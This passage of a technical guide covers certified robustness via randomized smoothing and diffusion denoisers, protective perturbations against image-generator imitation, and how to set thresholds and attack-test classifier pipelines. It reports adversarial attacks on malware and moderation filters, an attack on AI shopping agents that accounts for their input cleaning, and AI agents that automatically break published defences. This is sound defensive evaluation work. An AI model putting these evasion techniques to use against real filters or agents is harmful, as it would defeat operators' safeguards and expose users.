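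An attacker can exploit abstention. A change slightly smaller than R can bring the vote close to a tie. The system then abstains often, though it almost never returns a wrong label. If a website sends the photographs the system abstains on to a moderator, an attacker can fill the moderator's queue.

Adding more noise allows predictions to be certified against larger changes to the image, but it destroys detail. On ImageNet, the smoothed networks' accuracy on unaltered photographs was 67% with σ = 0.25, 57% with σ = 0.5 and 44% with σ = 1.0. These networks were trained on noisy images. An ordinary network does much worse because its training did not include such images.

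### Putting a denoiser first

*Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) places a denoiser between the noise and an unchanged classifier. The certificate still applies because the denoiser and classifier together count as one classifier. On ImageNet at a radius of 0.5, smoothing an ordinary ResNet-50 gave a certified accuracy of 4%, and adding a denoiser raised it to 33%. When the denoiser was trained using other networks, without access to the ResNet-50, certified accuracy was 31%, so a customer could add this protection to a commercial service without seeing its model.

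This denoiser only has to remove noise that the system itself added, which the attacker cannot control, whereas the defences that failed tried to remove an adversarial pattern designed to survive them. If an attack makes the denoiser fail on some copies, those copies count as votes for other labels, and the proof already limits how many votes the attack can change.

Diffusion models are trained to remove this kind of noise. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, combined a public diffusion model with a public classifier that had 88.6% accuracy on ImageNet, without training either further. They certified 1,000 photographs, using 10,000 noisy copies of each.

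| Noise σ | No attack | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 77.1% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 35.5% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

The zeros appear because the number of copies limits the radius that can be certified. With an α of 0.001, even a unanimous vote of 10,000 copies certifies a radius of only 3.2σ, which is 0.8 for the first row and 1.6 for the second. The zeros don't mean that attacks of size 1.0 would always succeed.

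At a radius of 0.5, the best earlier method had certified 57%. But at 3.0, a method that trained its networks for smoothing certified 23.4%, well above the diffusion method's 13.1%. Carlini and colleagues suggest that a diffusion model invents content when the noise is very strong, sometimes including evidence for the wrong class. For the same reason, they ran only one denoising step, which gives a blurry but mostly faithful picture. The usual multi-step process adds fresh noise at every step and produces sharper pictures with details that were not in the original.

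Part of the improvement came from using more training data. On CIFAR10 at a radius of 0.5, a classifier pretrained on a much larger dataset had a certified accuracy of 63.0%, while one trained only on CIFAR10 had 55.7%. Briefly fine-tuning the second classifier on denoised images raised its certified accuracy to 63.8%.

DiffPure also adds noise before it denoises, so a majority vote over its runs would have a certificate too, but a small one. The noise level it typically used on CIFAR10 corresponds to a σ of about 0.17 when pixel values run from 0 to 1, and even 100,000 unanimous runs would certify an ℓ2 radius of only about 0.6. The tests allowed an ℓ∞ change of 8/255, which has an ℓ2 size of up to 1.74, so the proof could not have supported most of the robustness they measured.

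### Certificates in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has mostly tried to avoid using a single σ for every image. If a system chose the noise level separately for each image, an attacker could alter the image to change that choice. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) proved that the certificate still holds wherever the chosen noise level stays constant. Its system takes one vote on the noise level and a second on the label, then certifies the smaller of the two radii. The error probabilities of the two votes add up. On CIFAR10, this method took about 60% longer than ordinary smoothing.

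A second approach needs no noise. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) builds networks from layers that cannot increase the distance between two inputs. The slope of the score then has a known limit, so the margin guarantee described earlier gives a certified radius after a single run, with no statistical error. The largest network has about two billion parameters. The table compares certified accuracy on ImageNet.

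| Method | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing, network trained on noise (2019) | 49% | 37% | 19% |
| Smoothing, diffusion denoiser (2022) | 71.1% | 54.3% | 29.5% |
| Smoothing, noise level chosen per photograph (2025) | 60.6% | 48.0% | 17.0% |
| Distance-limited network, no noise (2026) | – | 22.4% | – |

The first two rows use the best σ for each radius, so no single system achieves all three figures. The third row is one system. In Sun and colleagues' test, a fixed σ of 0.5 certified about 4 percentage points more at radii of 0.5 and 1.0 but nothing at 2.0. Their headline gain of 17.1% (7 percentage points) at a radius of 1.0 is relative to an earlier method that also adapted the noise.

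At a radius of 1.0, the network without noise certified less than half as many photographs as the diffusion denoiser, although it improved on an earlier network of its kind, which certified 14.2%. It did better at small radii. At 36/255 (0.14), a version trained for that radius certified 41.2% on ImageNet, and another version certified 81.7% on CIFAR10.

Certified accuracy is moderately lower than the robust accuracy achieved by adversarial training with an ℓ2 budget on CIFAR10. The best adversarially trained classifiers mentioned earlier had 66% robust accuracy at a budget of 0.85, while the highest certified accuracy in Carlini and colleagues' comparison was 52.4% at the slightly smaller radius of 0.75. Part of this gap may be uncertainty, because certified accuracy is a lower bound on true robustness and accuracy under attack is an upper bound.

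Under an ℓ∞ budget, smoothing does far worse than adversarial training. Covering every ℓ∞ change of 8/255 on CIFAR10 takes an ℓ2 radius of 1.74. Sun and colleagues certified 8.8% of images at 1.75, whereas adversarial training reached about 65% accuracy against AutoAttack at 8/255. On ImageNet, covering an ℓ∞ change of 4/255 would take a radius of 6.1, and a unanimous vote of 100,000 copies with σ = 1.0 certifies only 3.8. Smoothing faces a stricter test in this comparison, because an ℓ2 ball of that size also contains many changes that the ℓ∞ budget forbids. Even so, these certificates offer very little to an operator who needs protection against small changes to every pixel.

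### What else can an engineer prove?

The certificate covers changes made at the point where the system adds the noise. If the pipeline first shrinks a photograph, the radius R applies to the small image, but the attacker changes the large one. For a linear step such as resizing, the guaranteed radius for the uploaded photograph is R/s, where s is the largest factor by which the step can multiply the ℓ2 size of a change.

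Nearest-neighbour resizing copies some pixels and drops the rest, so s is 1 and a radius of 0.5 stays 0.5. Area scaling at a ratio of 4 averages blocks of sixteen pixels, so s is 1/4 and the radius becomes 2.0. Dividing both radii by the scaling ratio, to allow for the larger image, gives 0.125 and 0.5. Nearest-neighbour resizing thus loses three-quarters of the protection, which is consistent with the scaling attacks described earlier.

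Rounding has no such factor, because an arbitrarily small change in the input can cross a rounding boundary and move the output by a full step. The system can instead add its noise before rounding, so that the rounding becomes part of the classifier that the proof covers.

Rounding alone can also guarantee protection if every pixel is farther from its nearest rounding boundary than the budget allows it to move, as in image A. An engineer can check this without running an attack. On pure black-and-white digits, for example, rounding at 0.5 removes every change smaller than 0.5.

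More elaborate preprocessing steps are harder to check. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) notes that purifiers that adjust their denoising to the input can be difficult to analyse rigorously, and tries to certify them. The guidance in GDMP shows why such rigour is needed, since it seemed harmless when tested with a weak attack.

A proof must also cover the calculation that the software actually performs. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certifying 76.1% of CIFAR10 images at an ℓ1 radius of 3.0 (the ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute changes), compared with 29.2% for the best earlier method it tested. The method estimates the effect of the noise by treating the network as linear near each input, rather than relying only on a count of votes. Real networks are not exactly linear, so such figures are only as trustworthy as the proof that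 the approximation can't overstate p. An improvement this large should be independently checked before anyone relies on it.

### When the other side must commit first

Preprocessing can work without proof if the opponent has to act first and can't respond. Artists who try to protect their pictures from image generators are in the opponent's position. Someone who wants to imitate an artist can fine-tune a generator such as Stable Diffusion on a few of the artist's pictures. To prevent the imitation, the artist can add a faint adversarial change, called a protective perturbation, to the pictures before publishing them. A generator fine-tuned on the altered pictures then produces distorted images.

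Here the artist is the one who makes adversarial examples, and the imitator is the one who preprocesses. In the notation used so far, the artist looks for a small change δ that solves

maximise over δ: the smallest loss that any θ achieves on t(x + δ)

where θ stands for the weights of the fine-tuned generator and t for the imitator's preprocessing. The artist has to choose δ before knowing t. The imitator can download the picture, try several cleaning methods, look at the results and keep the best one. New protection can't reach copies that the imitator has already saved.

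*Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (Yang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes existing protective perturbations as largely ineffective when the imitator purifies pictures before fine-tuning. The purifiers it discusses include DiffPure. A variant called GrIDPure replaces DiffPure's long denoising process with several short ones to preserve more detail. DiffPure lost much of its apparent robustness when attackers optimised against it. But an artist's perturbation that targets only the generator has not been optimised against DiffPure, so DiffPure can still remove the protection.

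Their reply, AntiPure, tries to anticipate the purifier. One option was to find a perturbation that passes through purification unchanged and then disrupts fine-tuning. They judged this too difficult, because the purifier's random variation is much larger than the perturbation that has to survive it. AntiPure instead attacks the purifier, so that the cleaned picture itself comes out distorted. It does so in two ways:

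- It disturbs fine detail in small patches of the picture, because the purifier controls fine detail less tightly than overall shapes.
- It makes the purifier's output depend less on the denoising step it has reached, which disrupts its judgement of how much noise to remove.

Yang and colleagues report that AntiPure caused more distortion after purification and fine-tuning than earlier methods, with less visible change to the original. They explain that the purifier is a difficult target because it lacks the image encoder that makes Stable Diffusion easy to attack, its weights stay fixed so the artist can't corrupt them through training data, and it starts from a noise level at which the picture's overall structure is already settled. Because they don't expect to destroy that structure, they aim to make imitation harder and its results easier to recognise.

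AntiPure improves the perturbation, but the imitator still chooses how to clean the picture after the artist has released it. An imitator who learns about AntiPure can choose a purifier it wasn't designed to resist, and tests against representative purifiers can't measure how well the perturbation would withstand that one. To give lasting protection, a perturbation would have to work against every cleaning method that leaves the picture worth imitating.

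A small threshold change can catch attackers who stopped just below the old threshold, again because the defender moves after the attacker. A mail provider can use this advantage repeatedly by rescanning stored messages with preprocessing and thresholds chosen after the messages arrived. It has no such advantage over a sender who can test new messages against the updated filter.

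## How should a pipeline be configured and tested?

Senders who can query a filter can adjust their inputs in response to its decisions, so the filter loses the advantage of acting after they commit to an input. Before anyone else attacks the filter, its operator should therefore attack it in the exact configuration that senders will face. The test starts with a description of the attacker, because every later choice, including the threshold, depends on it.

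### Describing the attacker

The tester writes down what an attacker can change and by how much, in the units of the raw input. The units might be grey levels in an uploaded photograph, kilobytes added to a program or words changed in an email. Limits set after normalisation or padding can allow changes that no raw input could produce.

For the collimator network at CERN, Fink and colleagues based the separate noise limits on electronic noise in each monitor and the shared limit on fluctuations in the beam. Operators watch the network's output over many overlapping windows as a crystal turns, so an error in one window may not mislead them. Fink and colleagues therefore also searched for noise that causes errors in several windows in a row, and found errors that persisted across neighbouring windows. Similarly, if an operator removes whole videos, the test should count wrong decisions about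 videos rather than frames.

If the pipeline can refuse inputs, the tester must also decide how to count refusals. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi describe two policies for an app that the classifier labels harmless but a second model flags as suspicious. The pipeline can either hold the app for analysis or label it malicious. An attack that ends in a refusal has failed if the app is labeled malicious, but it still takes up an analyst's time if the app is held.

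Finally, the description covers what the attacker knows. A white-box test, as NIST defines it, must account for the preprocessing as well as the network's weights. Testers need a good reason to assume a less informed attacker, since Sitawarin and colleagues could usually identify ordinary preprocessing within a few hundred queries.

### Choosing a threshold with attacks included

The operating point should follow from what each kind of error costs:

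total cost = (missed malicious inputs × cost of a miss) + (false alarms × cost of a false alarm)

The tester has to include altered inputs when counting misses, and so needs attack results for every threshold under consideration. Reusing one set of altered inputs for all thresholds is misleading.

In this invented example, the malware detector from the first threshold table flags 80 of 100 malicious files at a threshold of 0.7. An attacker can lower any file's score by up to 0.2 and stops as soon as the file passes. One tester alters files to pass at 0.7 and reuses those altered files at lower thresholds, while another reruns the attack at each threshold.

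| Threshold τ | False positive rate | Detection without attack | Detection, files altered for 0.7 | Detection, attack rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1% | 80% | 60% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 92% | 92% | 80% |
| 0.3 | 20% | 98% | 98% | 92% |

At a threshold of 0.7, the attack gets 20 files past the detector, with scores just below 0.7. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 catches all 20, but an attacker who knows the new threshold can still get 12 files past it. Against that attacker, the lower threshold improves detection by 20 percentage points. Testing only with the reused files would overstate the gain as 32 points.

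This error can lead an operator to choose the wrong threshold. Suppose the detector scans 100,000 files, of which 100 are malicious, and one miss does as much harm as 250 false alarms. Of the three thresholds, 0.7 does the least harm if attackers alter none of the malicious files, and 0.5 does the least if they alter all of them. When the attacks are rerun, 0.5 becomes the better choice once attackers alter about half of the malicious files, but when the files are reused, it appears better once they alter only a fifth. An operator who relied on the reused files and expected attackers to alter 30% of malicious files would therefore choose 0.5 and accept about 4,000 extra false alarms without catching enough additional malicious files to justify them.

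For a pipeline with a single threshold, the tester can save time by lowering each input's score as far as the budget allows and recording the result. Those scores give an estimate of detection at every threshold. The tester should still rerun the attack at the chosen threshold, because a search aimed at that threshold may find successful attacks that the first search missed.

The shortcut fails if the pipeline also has a rejection threshold, because the input with the lowest score may be rejected. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi build the rejection threshold into the attack's loss, which penalises an altered app until its suspicion score is below the threshold by a set margin. Changing the rejection threshold changes the loss, so the attack may alter different features.

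### Fixing the threshold before the final test

The tester should choose the threshold on one set of data and measure the results on another. If the tester uses the same data for both, the false positive rate matches the target by construction, and the detection rate may be too high by chance. The tester should also use separate data to choose the defence's other settings, such as compression strength or the amount of added noise. But the tester may tune the attack on the final test inputs, because a real attacker can adjust an attack to each input.

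Setting a threshold for a low false positive rate takes a lot of data. With 10,000 harmless files, a threshold for a 0.1% rate depends on the ten highest scores, and the true rate could easily be half the target or nearly twice it. A fresh set of harmless files provides an independent check. If the files change over time, as malware does, the final test should use files collected after those used to train the model and set the threshold.

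### Attacking from the raw input

With the threshold fixed, the attack runs through every step from the raw input to the final decision. Fink and colleagues did this by writing the normalisation and padding as extra layers in front of the network, so that existing attack libraries could treat the whole pipeline as one model. The attack needs BPDA for steps without a usable gradient and EOT for random steps.

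*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) shows how much an attacker's knowledge of the cleaning step matters for AI agents that read web-shop pages. When the attacker did not know the agent's cleaning step, accuracy was 40.0% with JPEG compression and 39.6% with added noise. When the attacker accounted for that step, accuracy fell to 8.3% and 12.1%, respectively. The samples were small, but the drops are much larger than the margin of error on the two higher figures, which is about 12 percentage points. The attack on the noise defence averaged only two random draws per step, so averaging more might make it succeed more often.

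The attack program should save its altered inputs to disk, in the format that a user would upload. A separate script then loads each file and does the following:

- It measures the distance from the original in raw units.
- It runs the file through the deployed pipeline at the fixed threshold.
- If any step is random, it repeats the run and records how often the attack succeeds.

The corrected version of *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar arrangement, adopted after the first attack exceeded its budget. One script saves the final images, and a standalone script evaluates them against the original defence and data. The attack also includes images that the pipeline initially misclassified, because the pipeline might classify them correctly on a different random draw.

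### Planting an adversarial example

The separate script can reject false successes, but it can't find adversarial examples that the attack missed. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, designed a unit test for this second problem. Critics of the ensemble defence later used it. The test has four steps:

1. Around a test image, draw random points well inside the budget and others exactly at its edge.
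2. Run the original image and all the points through every layer except the last.
3. Train a new last layer with two classes, one for the original and the inside points and one for the edge points. If it can't separate them perfectly, skip the image.
4. Run the original attack on the new network. Every edge point is now an adversarial example, so a good attack should find one, or another like it.

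The score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds, and Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 0.95. They also run a random search that tries about as many inputs as the attack does. If the random search does nearly as well, the test is too easy to reveal much.

Zimmermann and colleagues checked 13 published evaluations, and 11 failed their test. In one of these, the attack found a planted example for only 4% of images. The code had let some of the network's internal statistics change during the attack. After the researchers froze those statistics and increased the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75, the attack passed with a perfect score and reduced the defence's robust accuracy from 60.15% to 1% or less.

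A pipeline with a detector needs two versions of the test. In the regular version, the detector accepts all the planted examples. But the detector may accept nearly every input in this artificial task, so an attack that ignores it could still pass. In the inverted version, the detector rejects the planted examples, and the attack must find one of them. One published attack that ignored the detector scored 0.26 and 0.63 on the two versions. A new attack that took the detector into account scored 0.99 and cut robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

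The test missed two flawed evaluations. In one, the attack tried to change the classifier's label even when it was already wrong, so it sometimes corrected the classifier's mistakes. The modified network labels every original image correctly, which hides this error. In the other, random search found the planted examples more than 75% of the time. A tester can make the test harder by adding inside points or by placing the new decision boundary closer to the edge points. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version and easing it until the attack almost always succeeds. If the attack falls short of that even on the easiest version, there is little reason to trust the robustness figure.

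To test a whole pipeline, the tester should draw the points around the raw input and include the preprocessing in step 2. Some inputs can't be used in this test. For example, rounding gives image A and every permitted change to it the same value, so no last layer could tell them apart. A pass shows only that the attack can find planted examples, which may be easier to find than real ones.

### What AutoAttack covers

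AutoAttack is a good starting point for a deterministic classifier with usable gradients. It combines versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, FAB, which looks for the smallest successful change, and Square Attack, which uses scores but no gradients. The variety helps because attacks fail in different ways. Against one defence that Zimmermann and colleagues studied, the original PGD attack left 32.32% robust accuracy, AutoAttack's version of PGD left 8.16%, and FAB left 0.71%.

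Preprocessing can make much of AutoAttack ineffective. Rounding leaves its gradient attacks without a usable gradient, so only Square Attack can make progress, and random steps make the scores Square Attack relies on vary between queries. AutoAttack has a version for random defences, but against the ensemble defence, ordinary PGD with 500 steps lowered robust accuracy by a further 8 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 13 on CIFAR-100, even before Zhang and colleagues adapted it to the defence. Averaging over more random draws also helped, but going beyond 100 draws per step brought no consistent improvement. For another pipeline, a tester can find the right number of draws by increasing it until robust accuracy stops falling.

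AutoAttack also tries to change the most likely class, but a system's decision may depend on a threshold instead. If a website removes photographs only when the model gives "prohibited" a probability of at least 0.9, an attacker only has to lower that probability to 0.89. AutoAttack would keep searching until another class became more likely, and would count the attack as a failure if none did. The tester can fix this by giving AutoAttack a two-class model in which the threshold τ serves as the score of the second class, although one of AutoAttack's usual loss functions doesn't work with only two classes.

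### Reporting the results

Detection under attack depends on the attacker's budget and the false positive rate, so a report should show how it changes with each. The next table continues the invented example. It assumes that adding 50 KB to a program lets the attacker lower its score by up to 0.2, and adding 100 KB by up to 0.4.

| False positive rate | No attack | Up to 50 KB added | Up to 100 KB added |
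|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80% | 60% | 0% |
| 5% | 92% | 80% | 60% |
| 20% | 98% | 92% | 80% |

Different figures from this table could support very different conclusions. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detector still catches most malware after the smaller attack but none after the larger one.

Jafari and Shameli-Sendi's results for real malware detectors show why defences need to be tested at several budgets. With no limit on the number of changed features, their attack succeeded at least 94% of the time against all eight defences, which makes the defences look about equally weak. With fewer than 10 changes, it succeeded more than 90% of the time against four defences that use a second model to spot altered apps, but only 36% of the time against PAD-SMA. That difference matters if each change risks breaking the malware.

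The report should also give the number of test inputs, the attack's settings, the unit-test score and the exact version of every preprocessing step. For a random pipeline, it should give the variation between runs. Zhang and colleagues ran each test ten times on 100 images and reported the mean and standard deviation.

### AI systems that write the attack

Adapting an attack to a pipeline takes expert time, which is one reason many published tests are weak. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured whether AI agents could do this work. The agents received the code of 51 defences from research projects and 24 that a self-study course had rewritten to be easy to analyse. An attack counted as a success if it cut accuracy by more than half.

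In the March 2025 version, the best agent on the research code, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, broke 11 of the 51 defences (21%). A different model broke 75% of the simplified ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the research defences running in a usable form but made only 22 of them differentiable. It usually failed on the others because some step had no simple smooth substitute. When a defence masked its gradients, the agent never found the right fix. Preprocessing was therefore a major obstacle for these agents, as it had been for many human testers.

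By July 2025, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reported that their strongest ensemble of agents broke 37% of the research defences and 87% of the simplified ones. The best single model they name, Claude Opus 4, broke 30% and 79%. Those models are more than a year old, so current ones can probably break more. *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents have since written attack algorithms for language models that outperform more than 30 existing methods. It proposes automated attack research as the minimum standard for testing defences.

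In the March 2025 tests, an agent's attempt to break one defence cost between $0.51 and $3.74. At that price, an operator could run an agent after every change to a pipeline. Attackers could afford it too, although the agents had the defence's source code, which an outsider might lack. The operator can check the example from a successful attack with the separate script, but a failed attack is weak evidence of robustness, particularly if the agent never got a useful gradient.

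### When to test again

A robustness figure applies only to the configuration the tester attacked. Changing the image library can alter the preprocessing even if the settings keep the same names. Switching from Pillow's bilinear scaling to OpenCV's, which skips pixels, might barely change ordinary accuracy but make image-scaling attacks much easier. A different resize method or output size can have the same effect.

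Before such a change, engineers can run a varied set of images through the old and new preprocessing and check whether the outputs are identical. If any differ, they should run a new attack. Replaying the saved adversarial inputs is also quick, but only a success is informative. If they all fail, the new pipeline may still be vulnerable to different adversarial inputs.

A new threshold needs a new test, because the altered inputs from the old test may score just below the old cut-off. Changing the threshold can also have an abrupt effect, as it did for the batch-cleaning defence on ImageNet, and accuracy on clean inputs may not reveal it. Retraining changes the scores even if the threshold stays the same, so a malware detector that is retrained every month needs a threshold check and a new attack each time.
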